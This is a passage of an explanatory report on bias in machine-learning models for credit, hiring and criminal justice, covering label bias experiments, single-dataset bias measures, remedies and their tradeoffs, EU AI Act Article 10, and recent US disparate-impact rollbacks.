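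False labels can still do harm when the gap between groups is small. In the Folktables, German credit and COMPAS data, the model could not easily distinguish members of the disadvantaged group, so it became worse at identifying favourable cases in both groups, which kept the gap fairly small.

The researchers also tested whether including the disadvantaged group in the training data helps when 20% of its favourable labels are wrong. In six of the eight pairs, the gap was smaller when they left the group out, though most of these differences were small compared with the variation between runs. The clearest difference was for marital status, where leaving out unmarried people also narrowed the gap when they used the original labels. This is weak evidence that extra data does harm, but a good reason to check a group's labels before collecting more data on that group.

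The researchers use "unbiased" to mean only that their test records are a random sample of the original data. The COMPAS test labels still come from police and court records and carry any bias in those records. The experiment therefore measures the effect of adding bias to data that may already be biased, and label bias could account for part of the original gap of 0.17. The researchers also flipped labels at random, whereas real errors may be concentrated in certain districts or kinds of case.

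### Measuring bias in a single data set

A developer usually has one data set and no clean version to compare it with. The researchers propose three measures for this situation:

- Representation difference is the advantaged group's share of the data minus the disadvantaged group's share. If 68% of the records are men's and 32% are women's, it is 0.36. Whether that is too high depends on whom the model will judge.
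- Separation difference, which is meant to detect label bias, compares how well a model ranks people with favourable labels above people with unfavourable ones.
- Proxy strength is the score in the last column of the table above.

Separation difference is the average of two differences in ranking accuracy, one across groups and one within them. Suppose a model ranks a good borrower from group A above a bad one from group B 90% of the time, but a good borrower from group B above a bad one from group A only 70% of the time. The difference across groups is 0.20. If the model ranks good borrowers above bad ones 85% of the time within group A and 81% of the time within group B, the difference within groups is 0.04. The separation difference is then (0.20 + 0.04)/2 = 0.12. False labels in group B should increase it, because some people labelled as bad borrowers will have the features of good ones.

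When the researchers injected one kind of bias at a time, the matching measure rose and the other two stayed fairly steady, except in COMPAS, where separation difference barely changed when labels were flipped. The measures were also somewhat useful for choosing a remedy. They indicated strong proxies and label bias for marital status in the Adult data, and removing the single most revealing feature greatly reduced the unfairness. They were low for Folktables, where the same step made almost no difference.

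Separation difference can't prove that labels are wrong, though. Blattner and Nelson found that credit scores rank minority applicants less accurately than others, largely because of what is in their credit files. That lower accuracy would raise the measure even if every label were correct. An accurate record of one group having less money would raise it too. The researchers behind the measure acknowledge that it may be impossible to distinguish biased data from accurate data on groups that really differ, and they set no threshold for a value that is too high. A high value is best treated as a reason to audit the labels.

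### What each remedy corrects

| Remedy | Source it corrects | When it can do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a better label | Label bias | The new label has errors of its own |
| Giving some records more weight | Underrepresentation, and selective labels if similar people were sometimes accepted | The records that gain weight have biased labels |
| Removing features | Proxy features that stand in for the group | The feature was correcting another error |
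| Setting a separate threshold for each group | None, but it can close the gap in decisions | The original predictions were accurate, so the extra loans default more often |
| Accepting a random sample of people the model would refuse | Selective labels and some feedback loops | Those accepted are worse off if they fail |
| Searching for an equally accurate model with a smaller gap | Arbitrary choices made during training | Accuracy is measured against a biased label |

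Switching to a better label is the most direct remedy where one exists, as it did for the health algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* recommends that developers compare several possible labels and, when carefully checked data on disadvantaged groups is scarce, prioritize using it to test models over training them, since a model tested on biased labels can look fair even when it isn't.

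Removing a feature is easy, but the effect is hard to predict because Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' rule for excluding features depends on a true outcome that nobody has observed.

Separate thresholds can move a disadvantage from one group to another. Suppose the lender with the 18-point gap has 1,000 applicants from each group and wants to keep making 1,020 loans. To equalize the approval rates, it approves 510 people from each group instead of 600 from group A and 420 from group B. This closes the racial gap, but the 90 people in group A who are no longer approved are those with the lowest scores among the 600, and many of them may be poor. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* identifies other cases in which constraints meant to improve fairness leave some subgroups significantly worse off. In US lending, using a different threshold for each race would also be disparate treatment.

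Accepting a random sample of people the model would refuse is the surest way to find out whether it is wrong about them. Suppose the model predicts that 25% of refused applicants from group B would default. The lender accepts 100 of them at random, and 15 default. The true rate is probably between about 9% and 23%, so the model seems to have overstated the risk. A sample of 1,000 with 150 defaults would narrow the range to between 13% and 17%, but the lender would have 150 bad loans. Courts can hardly release dangerous defendants at random, so researchers use the differences between strict and lenient judges instead. Even a random sample wouldn't correct label bias, because the same police would still record the rearrests.

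Searching among models works because different models can be equally accurate while making mistakes about different people. Suppose 500 people from each of two groups apply for loans, and 400 in each group would repay. Two models each make 200 mistakes:

| | Good borrowers refused, A | Good borrowers refused, B | Bad borrowers approved, A | Bad borrowers approved, B | Approval rate, A | Approval rate, B |
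|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 40 | 120 | 20 | 20 | 76% | 60% |
| Model 2 | 80 | 80 | 20 | 20 | 68% | 68% |

Both models are right about 80% of applicants, but the impact ratio is 0.79 for Model 1 and 1 for Model 2. A developer who looked only at accuracy could choose Model 1 by chance. The developer needs to know each applicant's group to compare the models, but neither model has to use that information to make decisions. Someone who tries hundreds of models will find a few with small gaps between groups by luck, so the chosen model needs another test on fresh data.

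### Whether fairness costs accuracy

The objection that fairness constraints make models less accurate came up with COMPAS. The argument is that training finds the most accurate model available and a fairness constraint rules some models out, so the best remaining model can't fit the training data any better than the original.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's reply, that a flawed label is a poor measure of accuracy, also applies to lending. At the bank with false defaults, 72 of every 1,000 borrowers in group B really defaulted, and staff falsely recorded defaults for another 32. A model that predicted every borrower's real outcome would mismatch 32 of the labels and appear 96.8% accurate, while one that reproduced the staff's errors would appear 100% accurate. Correcting the second model would look like a loss of 3.2 percentage points in accuracy, although its predictions would have improved.

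The reply doesn't help the bank that has accurate records, where someone has to decide whether wider access to credit is worth the extra defaults. The downside may be small, as it was for the error-rate constraint that Cofone and Khern-am-nuai tested on COMPAS data, but it has to be measured case by case.

High accuracy on past data also doesn't guarantee good results in use. Liu and colleagues cite outside tests of a widely used hospital model for detecting sepsis. It missed 67% of patients who had sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. In a large trial they also describe, caseworkers largely ignored a program's suggestions of training and job schemes for unemployed people. Correcting a model's bias will achieve little if staff disregard its output, so Liu and colleagues argue for comparing people's outcomes with and without the system.

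### Training data under the EU AI Act

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act sets out duties for the data used to train high-risk systems, and several of them match the sources of bias above. Developers must state what they assume their data measure, which would include the assumption that rearrest measures reoffending. They must look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, especially in feedback loops, where a system's outputs influence its later inputs, and take appropriate steps to prevent or reduce those biases. They must also identify gaps in the data that prevent compliance, and ensure the data are sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors.

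According to the National Law Review, high-risk systems include those for employment, credit assessment and law enforcement. The duties were to apply to these systems from August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

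The same regulation lets developers use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias when other data would not be enough. They must protect the data and delete them once they have corrected the bias. This removes one obstacle to checks that require data on group membership.

Article 10 gives no numerical test like the four-fifths rule. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* criticizes the law for leaving developers to work out how much effort is enough. Accurate records of an unequal society could also meet the requirement to be free of errors, so historical bias would have to be addressed under the broader duty to look for discrimination.

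### Disparate impact in US law

US federal agencies are retreating from disparate impact. President Trump signed an executive order in April 2025 that aims to end its use "to the maximum degree possible", according to Taft's *Executive Order 14281*. But an executive order can't repeal a statute, and Congress wrote disparate-impact claims in employment into the Civil Rights Act in 1991, according to HR Dive.

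In hiring, the main step so far is the June 2026 opinion that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional. The Justice Department explained that, under the opinion, an employer need only show that a hiring practice is reasonable, is useful or serves a valid business purpose. A challenger must prove that the practice caused the unequal outcomes and identify an equally effective alternative whose outcomes are less unequal. For a hiring model, that alternative could be another model of similar accuracy, but a rejected applicant would rarely have the data to find one.

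The opinion does not change the statute, but the National Law Review reported in July that the EEOC planned to finish withdrawing the guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed disparate impact from the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, effective July 21, 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* describes the amendments as clarifying what the statute requires. Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development group sued in October over the change. The NCLC, a consumer law centre, notes that an earlier case in Washington also seeks to overturn the rule.

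Lenders can still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws, and according to a legal analysis on Mondaq, they should keep testing for disparate impact and watch for proxy discrimination. The federal position on housing may change too, since the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program reports that the housing department has proposed rescinding its own disparate-impact provisions.

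New Jersey, by contrast, has adopted its own disparate-impact rule. The Mortgage Bankers Association is suing to block it, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious decisions that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). That objection is strongest against separate thresholds for each race and weaker against correcting false defaults or choosing a better label, because a lender can do either and still apply the same rule to every applicant.
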